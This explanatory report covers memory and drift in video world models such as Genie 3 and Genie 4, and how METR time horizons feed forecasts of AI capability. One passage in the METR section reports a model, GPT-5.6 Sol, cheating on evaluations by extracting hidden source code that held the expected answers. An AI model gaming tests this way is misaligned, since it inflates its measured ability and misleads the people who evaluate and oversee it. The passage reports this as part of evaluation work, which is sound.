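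Scores for single frames can also miss a video that has stopped moving, because a frozen picture that looks good would keep its high score. *ABot-World-0* (2026) lists slowing motion and frozen pictures among the forms of drift, alongside falling quality and objects that change identity. Measures also differ in what they count as decline. *Self-Forcing++* rejects an existing measure as unreliable for long videos and proposes another that also counts over-exposure.

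Developers have shown much longer runs but measured them little. *Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) reports scores for 60-second runs and shows a single 500-second example. *LongForcing* shows pictures from runs of up to 24 hours. *Alaya-EVOKE* (2026), whose model stores the world's state separately, presents six frames from each two-hour run, or one every 24 minutes. Such samples can show that the picture hasn't collapsed, but they can't show whether a house the player passed in the first minute is still there in the second hour.

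## Genie 3 and memory in later video world models

A video model can produce sharp pictures for hours and still draw a different house whenever the player returns to the same spot. Google DeepMind gave separate figures for these two abilities when it announced Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from a text description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, claim that the model's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes but its visual memory goes back only about one minute.

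Genie 3's claimed one-minute memory would cover 1,440 frames at 24 frames a second, while GameNGen could use only the previous 64. If the claim is right, a player who turns away from a temple and looks back 40 seconds later should find the same temple. After three minutes, the player may find a different temple, even if the picture looks just as good.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

The table gives the developer's claims for three generations, some of them as reported in the press.

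| | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Resolution | up to 360p | 720p | 720p |
| Frames per second | no figure | 24 | 24 |
| Length of interaction | up to a minute | a few minutes | a few minutes, later about one |
| Memory of places out of view | claimed without a figure | about one minute | about two minutes |

Genie 2 turned a single image into a world that a player explored with a keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Genie 2* that the model could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Only a version with lower image quality ran in real time. When DeepMind launched Genie 3, it put Genie 2's consistency at no more than 20 seconds, a third of the original claim, according to StartupCafe's *Google lansează un model de inteligență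 artificială care poate genera lumi interactive*. Willison noted at the time that nobody outside the company could try Genie 2.

DeepMind acknowledges limits in Genie 3. An agent can perform only a narrow range of actions, multiple independent characters are hard to simulate, and depictions of real places aren't accurate. Text in the generated worlds is often legible only if the user's description included it.

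Subscribers in the United States got access to Genie 3 in January 2026 through a web app that limited each world to 60 seconds at launch (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The app doesn't save a world's state. According to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, players can revisit a world only by regenerating it from the same prompts, which can give a different result.

Genie 4 added sound and speech, and lets players change the world by typing during play. DeepMind had shown that last feature with Genie 3 but left it out of the first version of the web app. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. DeepMind had claimed several minutes of general consistency for Genie 3 but only one minute of memory, so the doubling makes sense only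 if the two minutes refer to memory.

Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers on 18 November 2026. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that it runs for about one minute at a time, so subscribers can't test whether its memory of a place lasts two minutes. Google recommends Genie 3 for longer sessions. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* says the company extended Genie 3's sessions from 60 seconds to three minutes.

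### Sharp pictures and unchanged places

Announcements often present remembering a place and avoiding degradation as one ability, but a model can do either without the other. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a page about Genie 3, says in one sentence that the model recalls details on a return visit and that its worlds don't degrade in long use. Oasis could draw a good landscape after the player looked at the sky, but the mountain was gone. Another model could keep the mountain while its colours slowly faded.

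Outsiders have tested both claims about Genie 3 only in runs of up to about a minute. In WorldRoamBench's 60-second runs, Genie 3's pictures drifted somewhat less than those of the open models. But Google's help page lists streams that get darker over time as a known issue, so the claim that worlds don't degrade is too strong even for a session of that length.

The claim that Genie 3 stays coherent for several minutes is more doubtful. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, reporting on a Google talk at the Game Developers Conference, puts the limit at around a minute, after which the scene quickly breaks down. This report is second-hand, but outsiders can now check the limit in the three-minute sessions.

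Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* warns that details can shift and objects may not persist in the model's worlds, and that this becomes more noticeable in long sessions, after complicated edits and when the player moves around a scene. Players move around to leave a place and come back to it, so the warning covers ordinary use of the model's memory.

### Four ways to remember a place

The simplest kind of memory is a longer history of frames. LingBot-World, an open model from January 2026, takes this approach, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe Genie 3 as referring back to a growing record of past frames. All the information in a frame remains available as long as the frame stays in the history, but the amount of computation rises quickly. If every new frame is compared with all the earlier ones, a three-minute session needs nine times as many comparisons as a one-minute session. A real-time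 model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame.

A second method, used by WorldMem and Context as Memory, stores old frames with the camera's position and direction, and retrieves the few that show what the camera is about to see. If the camera faces north with a 70-degree field of view, a stored frame taken from the same spot but facing 20 degrees further east overlaps with 50 degrees of the new view. A frame facing 60 degrees east overlaps with 10 degrees, and one facing south doesn't overlap at all, so the software chooses the first. However, two frames can overlap by this measure even when a wall stands between their camera positions, and a model that estimates the camera's position incorrectly retrieves the wrong frames.

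Retrieved frames also show a scene as it was when they were generated. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a gate when the player turns away. If the player looks back twenty seconds later, the best matching frame still shows the cart on the road. To put the cart at the gate, the model has to infer its current position from its earlier motion and the time that has passed.

State-space models instead compress everything so far into a running state of fixed size. In the simplest version, the new state is *a* times the old state plus the new input, with *a* slightly below 1. If *a* is 0.999 per frame, a frame's contribution shrinks to 24% after 1,440 frames. If *a* is 0.995, less than 0.1% is left. Practical versions track many numbers and can learn what to keep, but a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a growing world. The advantages are that each frame takes the same amount of computation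 however long the session lasts, and that the state could include the cart's speed as well as its position.

The last method stores an explicit three-dimensional scene. In Gaussian splatting, for example, the scene is a cloud of small coloured blobs, each with a fixed position, and the software can draw the cloud from any angle. A wall can't move between visits unless something changes the stored scene. But somebody has to build the scene first, and a basic version is a snapshot, so the cart stays where it was when the software recorded it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie 3's worlds are far more dynamic because the model creates them frame by frame.

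*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of access to past frames on one model, LingBot-World v2, without retraining it. The first version used the complete history, the second used only recent frames, and the third used recent frames plus older ones that matched the current view, within the same limit as the second. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

| Frames the model could see | Same person | Same object | Same surroundings | Correct state after an event | Time per video |
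|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 322 s |
| Recent frames | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 260 s |
| Recent frames and matching views | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 263 s |

Retrieval restored most of what the short history lost and added less than 1% to the running time. It even did slightly better than the complete history at recognising people.

The last score column is only weak evidence that retrieval helps with events out of view. The version with retrieval correctly answered about 25 more of the 480 questions about events than the version with the complete history. A video in which the event never starts scores zero on all eight of its questions, so three more failed starts in the complete-history version could account for nearly the whole difference.

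### How a revisit test works

A revisit test moves the camera away from something and brings it back. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the camera turns left until the target is out of sight and then turns back, three times in a row.

Suppose the target is a red armchair. In each frame of a return, software finds the chair and converts its pixels into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. It compares this list with the lists from the opening frames using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It keeps the best match for each frame, and the average of these is the score for that return. Suppose the chair scores 0.90 on the first return and 0.80 on the second. On the third, the model draws a side table in its place, so that return scores 0. The average over the three returns is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0) / 3, or about 0.57.

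The test always compares each return with the opening frames. A test that compared it with the previous return could miss a gradual change, such as a chair that becomes a little browner every time.

Scores fell with each return. Averaged over nine models, the score for an object's appearance dropped by 0.229 between the first and third returns, and the score for a person's identity dropped by 0.217. Success on a single return is therefore weak evidence that a place will stay consistent on later ones.

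Some of this fall comes from steering errors. The models followed the commanded rotation less accurately with each return, and a chair just outside the frame scores 0 even if the model would have drawn it correctly. Zhou and colleagues looked separately at 431 runs of indoor and outdoor scenes in which the camera had actually left and come back. The three scores for surroundings still fell by 0.135 to 0.152. When the second departure was up and down instead of left and right, the surroundings scored 0.152 lower than expected from repeating the left-right movement.

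Another benchmark, *WorldMark* (2026), deals with bad steering by skipping runs in which the model didn't follow the command and comparing only frames whose directions match within 3 degrees. This isolates memory better, but a model that steers badly may have few runs left to score.

*R2M-Bench* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, a video that hardly changes. If the picture is blurred or nearly frozen, every frame resembles the opening, including those from the return. The benchmark therefore compares each revisit with ordinary frames from the same video, and gives credit only if the revisit matches the original place better than those frames do. It tests seven models on 100 scenes, with three routes through each.

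### Results for nine models

The table shows part of Zhou and colleagues' results. Picture quality covers the sharpness of single frames. The last column combines eight yes-or-no questions about an event, such as whether it had progressed when the camera returned and whether its final state was right.

| Model | Picture quality | Same person | Same object | Same surroundings | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
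| HY-WorldPlay | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| SANA-WM | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| YUME | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LingBot-World | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Evoke | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
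| DreamX-World | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

A video world model's picture quality is a poor predictor of its memory. HY-WorldPlay has by far the best memory for people, objects and surroundings, but six other models produce better single frames. DreamX-World ranks second for picture quality but second-worst for memory of surroundings.

Newer versions of a model don't reliably have better memory. Matrix-Game 3.5 did worse than Matrix-Game 3 on six of the seven measures of static memory, and people were almost never recognisable when the camera returned to them. The second LingBot-World preserved people's identities and objects better than the first but surroundings less well, although WorldProbe found that the content of its images lasted longer. A remedy for drift can therefore leave memory unchanged or make it worse.

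HY-WorldPlay's low score for events seems to be mainly due to the prescribed event often failing to start, and much less to the model forgetting what happened. The event started in only 19 of 60 videos (31.7%). The overall score of 0.294 corresponds to about 141 correct answers, and those 19 videos have 152 questions between them, so about 93% of the answers were correct once an event had begun. However, the events that did start may have been the easier ones.

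A model can keep the surroundings stable while events unfold in them. Evoke, which stores the world's state separately from the pictures, came second on five of the seven static measures and third on events. It differs from the other models in too many ways to attribute these results to the stored state alone.

These automatic scores mostly agree with human judgement. When people compared pairs of videos, their choices matched the scores in 78.5% to 92.5% of cases. The depth measure was the weakest, with a correlation of only 0.30 between its ranking of the nine models and people's ranking.

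Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SceneMemBench*, tested eight models, including Genie 3. For the six open models, they removed the effect of poor steering by supplying the earlier footage themselves. In one task, the model receives recorded footage of a camera turning 270 degrees and generates the remaining 90, which return the camera to its starting view. Every model receives the same error-free footage, so a mistake in the final frame can't come from its own earlier errors.

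They also require views that the history doesn't contain. For example, the camera might move past a statue and then look back at it from the other side of a square. Models generally did worse at this than at returning to a view already in the history. Their strengths in this controlled test often differed from their strengths when generating the whole journey.

Genie 3 and the commercial model HappyOyster, which run as closed web services, were tested only on whole journeys, so their results reflect steering and drift as well as memory. That test has 60 cases per model, and its judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is made by the same company as Genie 3. None of these benchmarks includes Genie 4.

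### Agents in generated worlds

Developers hope to train agents in generated worlds because writing a text prompt is cheaper than building a new game or a real kitchen. Since Genie 2, DeepMind has used its SIMA agent, which follows everyday-language instructions in 3D games, in these worlds. In one example, Genie 2 generated a wood with two houses, and SIMA opened the red door or the blue door as instructed. Parker-Holder and colleagues also used the agent to test the world by telling it to turn around or go behind a house and checking whether the scene stayed consistent.

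Genie 3 allowed longer sequences of actions. SIMA received a goal and sent its movements to Genie 3, which was not given the goal and only predicted the result of each movement. This separation matters because a model given the goal could simply draw it as achieved. DeepMind published these tests as examples, without success rates. TechSpot describes SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, as an agent designed to play video games by itself. DeepMind still lists training agents such as SIMA as a future use of Genie 4.

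The robot demonstration for Genie 4 lacks this separation. Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, divides a task into steps and sends them as captions while Genie 4 draws the scene. According to Mynavi News, the resulting video shows a humanoid robot called Apollo playing draughts. If a caption describes the robot picking up a piece, Genie 4 may show this whether or not a real gripper could do it. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that Genie 4 can illustrate a plan than that the plan would work.

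Video worlds could mislead agents, as the prompted simulation of ALFWorld did. Almost none of the agents' successes in that simulation carried over to the real environment. If a simulated door opens however the agent touches it, training will reward careless touches. In a world with too little friction, the agent would learn to push too gently.

Forgetting by the world model would do subtler damage, because it makes the agent's own memory less useful. Suppose an agent has left a key in a room. Going back for it takes 20 steps and finding another takes 50, so in a reliable world the agent should go back. If the key is still there with probability *q*, going back takes 20 + (1 − *q*) × 50 steps on average, which is more than 50 if *q* is below 0.4. Training in such a world would teach the agent to ignore what it remembers, which is the wrong habit for a long episode in the real world.

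Some errors are harmless. The Qwen team's search agent learned useful habits from entirely fictional facts. An agent learning to steer around furniture may be unaffected if the sofa changes colour, and tasks that finish within the model's memory avoid most of the problem. According to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, developers can already use the model to train robots and agents, so the length of such tasks matters in practice.

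### Does a consistent world show an internal model?

DeepMind describes Genie 3's consistency as emergent, meaning that it arose from training without a built-in 3D scene. This supports the view that the network has formed an internal model of the world. To draw a house from a new angle, for example, it has to narrow the door and hide the path behind the wall, even though no earlier frame shows exactly that picture. A network that does this repeatedly must represent something about where things are.

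Returning to a view the model has already seen is weaker evidence, because the model could copy the earlier frame. Models have more difficulty with new viewpoints, which suggests that some of their success depends on such copying. The raw scores for the two tasks aren't strictly comparable, though, because Si and colleagues' software could choose a better-matching reference frame near the end of the turn for familiar views but didn't do so for new ones.

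The comparison on LingBot-World v2 is another reason to interpret consistency cautiously. Giving the same network access to older matching frames raised its score for surroundings from 0.61 to 0.69. The network's knowledge of the world hadn't changed, so the score partly measures which frames the software supplies.

A stable scene doesn't have to obey the laws of physics either, and Rivas and colleagues concede that Genie 3's worlds don't always do so. A model can easily do well on a revisit test by keeping everything still. Zhou and colleagues note that two earlier benchmarks, MBench and STEVO-Bench, found that models with strong spatial consistency tend to keep their scenes static, and HY-WorldPlay fits this pattern.

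Consistency on return is therefore reasonable evidence that a model represents the layout of a place, especially from new angles, but it is weak evidence that the model represents how the place should change. LingBot-World's 0.81 for events is more relevant to that, though a model may have learned only that candles in videos get shorter. A stricter test would be to run the same scene of a lit candle twice, turning the camera away for ten seconds the first time and forty the second. A model that tracks the burning should draw a shorter candle after forty seconds, while one that has learned only what burnt candles look like could draw the same stump both times.

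## What coherence adds to forecasts of AI capability

If coherence is the main thing models lack for long jobs, improving it should quickly make them far more useful. *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a podcast interview from May 2024, contains an early discussion of this idea. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that models might already be as smart as the smartest people from one token to the next, but that after five minutes they no longer wrote code that served a project's aims. He asked whether training on long tasks would therefore produce human-level systems almost at once.

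Schulman, who led the later stages of model training at OpenAI, partly agreed. He thought that improvement on long tasks "might go quite far", but he expected other weaknesses to remain, such as a lack of taste in research and trouble with ambiguity. He predicted that within a year or two models would carry out whole coding projects. He also expected them to recover better from mistakes, perhaps with little extra training. OpenAI had needed only about 30 examples to teach early versions of ChatGPT that they couldn't do things like send an email, and the models generalized this to other abilities they lacked.

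Schulman also raised the possibility of "phase transitions", in which a model that reaches a certain level can suddenly handle much longer tasks. He said that people seem to use the same mental processes to plan for next month and next year, and that models might do the same.

His prediction about coding has held up well, and AI systems tested in late 2026 still showed the weak judgement he expected. It is harder to say whether there has been a phase transition, because that depends on how one measures progress.

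### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Some tasks have only an estimated time.
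2. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half. β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

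The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent parts, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Such a task requires both coherence and debugging skill, and the horizon doesn't separate the two.

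### From one hour to sixteen

The table shows estimates from METR's current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
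| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake that affected its estimates. METR originally estimated Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least four times in a little over a year. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Using its January 2026 data, it estimated 89 days for models released since 2024, and later estimates are closer to four months. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth would bring the horizon to about 52 hours (a little over one 40-hour working week) if the doubling time is seven months, 128 hours if it is four months, and 275 hours (nearly seven working weeks) if it is 89 days.

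METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, it needs both shorter and longer tasks, and it has few very long ones. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR more often had to estimate how long humans would need for the long tasks. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had already called the set of tasks nearly saturated in its February progress report.

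Cheating makes the newest estimates even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats the runs with cheating, and METR trusts none of these values. An agent that spends hours looking for hidden answers may be coherent, but its success is weak evidence that it can do the work.

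METR has since moved towards other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was a larger update, with more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

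### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need to do it. Radioactive decay follows the same pattern, since an atom is equally likely to decay in any second, however old it is. One reason to expect this of agents is that a longer task has more steps at which an attempt can fail, as in the formula for compounding errors.

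If Ord's model is right, the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, *h*, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete half of all two-hour tasks and a quarter of all four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 × *h*, or about 39 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be less than two minutes.

The ratio of 0.32 is easy to test, because METR also estimates 80% horizons.

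| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 77 s | 37 s | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

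The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's older set of tasks, and the rest come from the current set. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Opus 4.6 figures predate the March correction. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Every ratio is below 0.32. The half-life model would have overestimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon by a factor of 3.4, or about seven months of progress if horizons double every four months.

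OpenAI's records of its own research provide another test of the half-life model, in which a constant failure rate means that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The model predicts about 21% for the longer tasks. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, and the model predicts only 5% for the longer tasks. These are real tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the longer ones may have been easier in other ways. But METR's data also show success falling more gradually with length than the model predicts.

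### Why success falls so gradually

One explanation is that agents are most likely to fail near the start of a task. An agent may misread its instructions in the first few minutes but be fairly unlikely to fail once it has a working program. Ord came to favour this view in 2026, concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). He drew on curves of the form exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is lower. Hamilton found κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

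The same pattern can also appear when the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Averaged over both groups, its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes and its 50% horizon about 118 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. The agent fails many short tasks in the hard group, which lowers the 80% horizon, while the long tasks it completes are almost all in the easy group. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

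Failures unrelated to task length would have a similar effect. If an agent fails 10% of tasks of every length because the tests are broken or the instructions are unclear, and otherwise has a constant failure rate per unit of task length, the ratio drops from 0.32 to 0.20.

METR's data show that tasks differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every task, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

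Zhao proves that METR's fitted curves can't be used to tell whether the failure rate falls within each task or the tasks differ in difficulty. If β is below 1, the failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising. For Opus 4.5, the ratio of 0.09 implies a β of about 0.58.

Repeated runs can help to separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally hard two-hour task, because it works for two hours at the same failure rate either way. The same should hold for any length and its double, however much difficulty varies from task to task. If the failure rate falls as the agent works, the second hour of the longer task is safer than a fresh start, so a task with the same chance of success as two one-hour runs should be longer than two hours.

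Zhao found the opposite in METR's older data. When he compared runs from different batches, the matching length was less than double for all five leading models. Agents therefore repeated their success or failure on a task more consistently than a constant or falling failure rate would predict. A separate analysis that Zhao cites supports this. The horizon at which an agent succeeds in four out of four attempts was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon, while a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

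This is evidence against Ord's later view, but it doesn't establish that agents become more likely to fail as they work. Human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI system. Zhao's test also assumes that a long task resembles a short one that continues for longer, which can't be confirmed with METR's data. The result for the newer tasks also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Giving agents the same task at several lengths would be more informative.

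### What limits long tasks?

Patel's suggestion that coherence is the main remaining bottleneck is most convincing when a model clearly has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it broke its own rule in the start-up simulation. In its original paper, METR also attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. If a model can do each part of a month-long project and stay on track for the month, it should be able to do the whole project.

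But in OpenAI's results, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This 54-point gap is about five times the gap between the two ranges of task length, though the kinds of work may also differ in length. Poor coherence is also unlikely to explain models' poor results in METR's judgement tests, because rating a philosophical argument, for example, doesn't require an agent to remember what it did a week earlier.

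Another view is that coherence follows from per-step accuracy, so forecasters don't need to treat it as a separate ability. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the formula for compounding errors implies that time horizons grow exponentially. This explanation is attractive because it requires no sudden discovery.

But the formula fits METR's tasks poorly. If an agent always solves one two-hour task and always fails another, the difference can't be explained by random errors alone. The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes and the tendency of some models to make more errors after seeing their earlier ones. It's still plausible that better models make fewer mistakes of every kind and that their horizons grow as a result, but this looser version can't be used to predict how far ahead an 80% or 99% horizon is.

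The argument that the harness is the main limit rests largely on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum effort differed by 36 percentage points between two harnesses. If software that preserves a model's reasoning can make such a difference, a company could get its agents to complete longer tasks without training a new model. Forecasts that extrapolate from one model to the next would not account for this kind of progress.

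METR's estimates seem less sensitive to the harness. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new testing software, and most results stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. Those intervals are wide, so the comparison rules out only a large effect from the harness. METR also chooses and adjusts a harness for each model on a separate set of tasks before the main test, so fewer models should do badly because of an unsuitable harness. The harness therefore probably explains some large differences on particular tests, but it is a poor explanation for a trend that has continued for years.

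Long jobs may also require lasting learning, which is a separate ability from coherence. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new employee or freelancer who knows little about the company. A person who has done a job for a year does it better because they know which customers complain, which parts of the code break and how quickly the manager expects work. Most agents start each new job with the same trained network they used for the last one.

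A simulated year can show whether an agent uses what it learned months earlier, but not whether it improves from one run to the next, because each run starts from nothing. The board game test EBR-bench comes closer to measuring this because agents keep their notes between playthroughs, and by October 2026 leading models did better with practice. Notes may eventually be enough for many jobs, but they are better suited to recording facts, such as a supplier's prices, than skills. An agent could therefore stay perfectly coherent for a year without getting better at its work.

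### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

METR compared trends for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. The drop in doubling time from seven months to about four is an acceleration, but not the kind of phase transition Schulman described.

Results for single releases are much less regular. In 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when OpenAI's o3 was already at 92 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this jump could be a statistical artefact, because the confidence interval is wide. In simulated shops, Opus 4.8 earned about half as much as the model it replaced. Forecasters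 can therefore predict the best result at the end of the year with more confidence than the result of the next model.

The choice of measure can also make the same progress look smooth or sudden. This example applies the formula for compounding errors to a series of models whose error rate per step halves with each generation.

| Generation | Per-step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
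|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 138 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 277 | 8% |
| 4 | 99.875% | 554 | 29% |
| 5 | 99.938% | 1,109 | 54% |
| 6 | 99.969% | 2,218 | 73% |

Per-step accuracy seems to have stopped improving, the length of task that models can complete doubles steadily, and within four generations they go from almost never completing the 1,000-step task to usually completing it. A forecaster who tracked only the last column might conclude that the models had suddenly become coherent. The sudden change would still matter to someone who wants to automate a 1,000-step job, because an agent that succeeds 1% of the time is useless to them.

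OpenAI's records show how much the required reliability can affect the estimated time horizon. If its two ranges of tasks have typical lengths of three and six hours, drawing a METR-style curve through each month's two success rates gives these rough horizons.

| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 21 minutes | 17 minutes |

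Over seven months, the agents became much better at tasks that take hours but not much more dependable on short ones. Their 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, while their 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Each curve is based on just two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But the October value is close to the 16 minutes Naam estimated separately from OpenAI's records.

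The choice of models can also affect the estimated pace of progress. In November, METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic, measured by a general index rather than time horizons, had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the data look more like sustained acceleration.

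### What forecasters use

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, has used time horizons heavily in its forecasts. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that the project called METR's test the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project estimates how long a task an AI system must complete before it can automate most programming, then extends the trend in time horizons to that length. The resulting date depends strongly on the doubling time and the required reliability.

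Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the best measured horizon at the end of 2026. In January the best was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have accelerated, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would exceed 15. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in the spring. Her forecast was probably too low because horizons grew so quickly. That growth has also made the forecast hard to score, since METR can't tell from its tasks whether any model has passed 24 hours.

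The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts when AI will reach human level, instead of extending one trend. In its June 2026 results, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That includes abilities that METR's software tasks don't cover, so the 2050 forecast doesn't directly contradict a rapid rise in time horizons. Still, someone who thinks coherence is the last major obstacle should expect a much earlier date.

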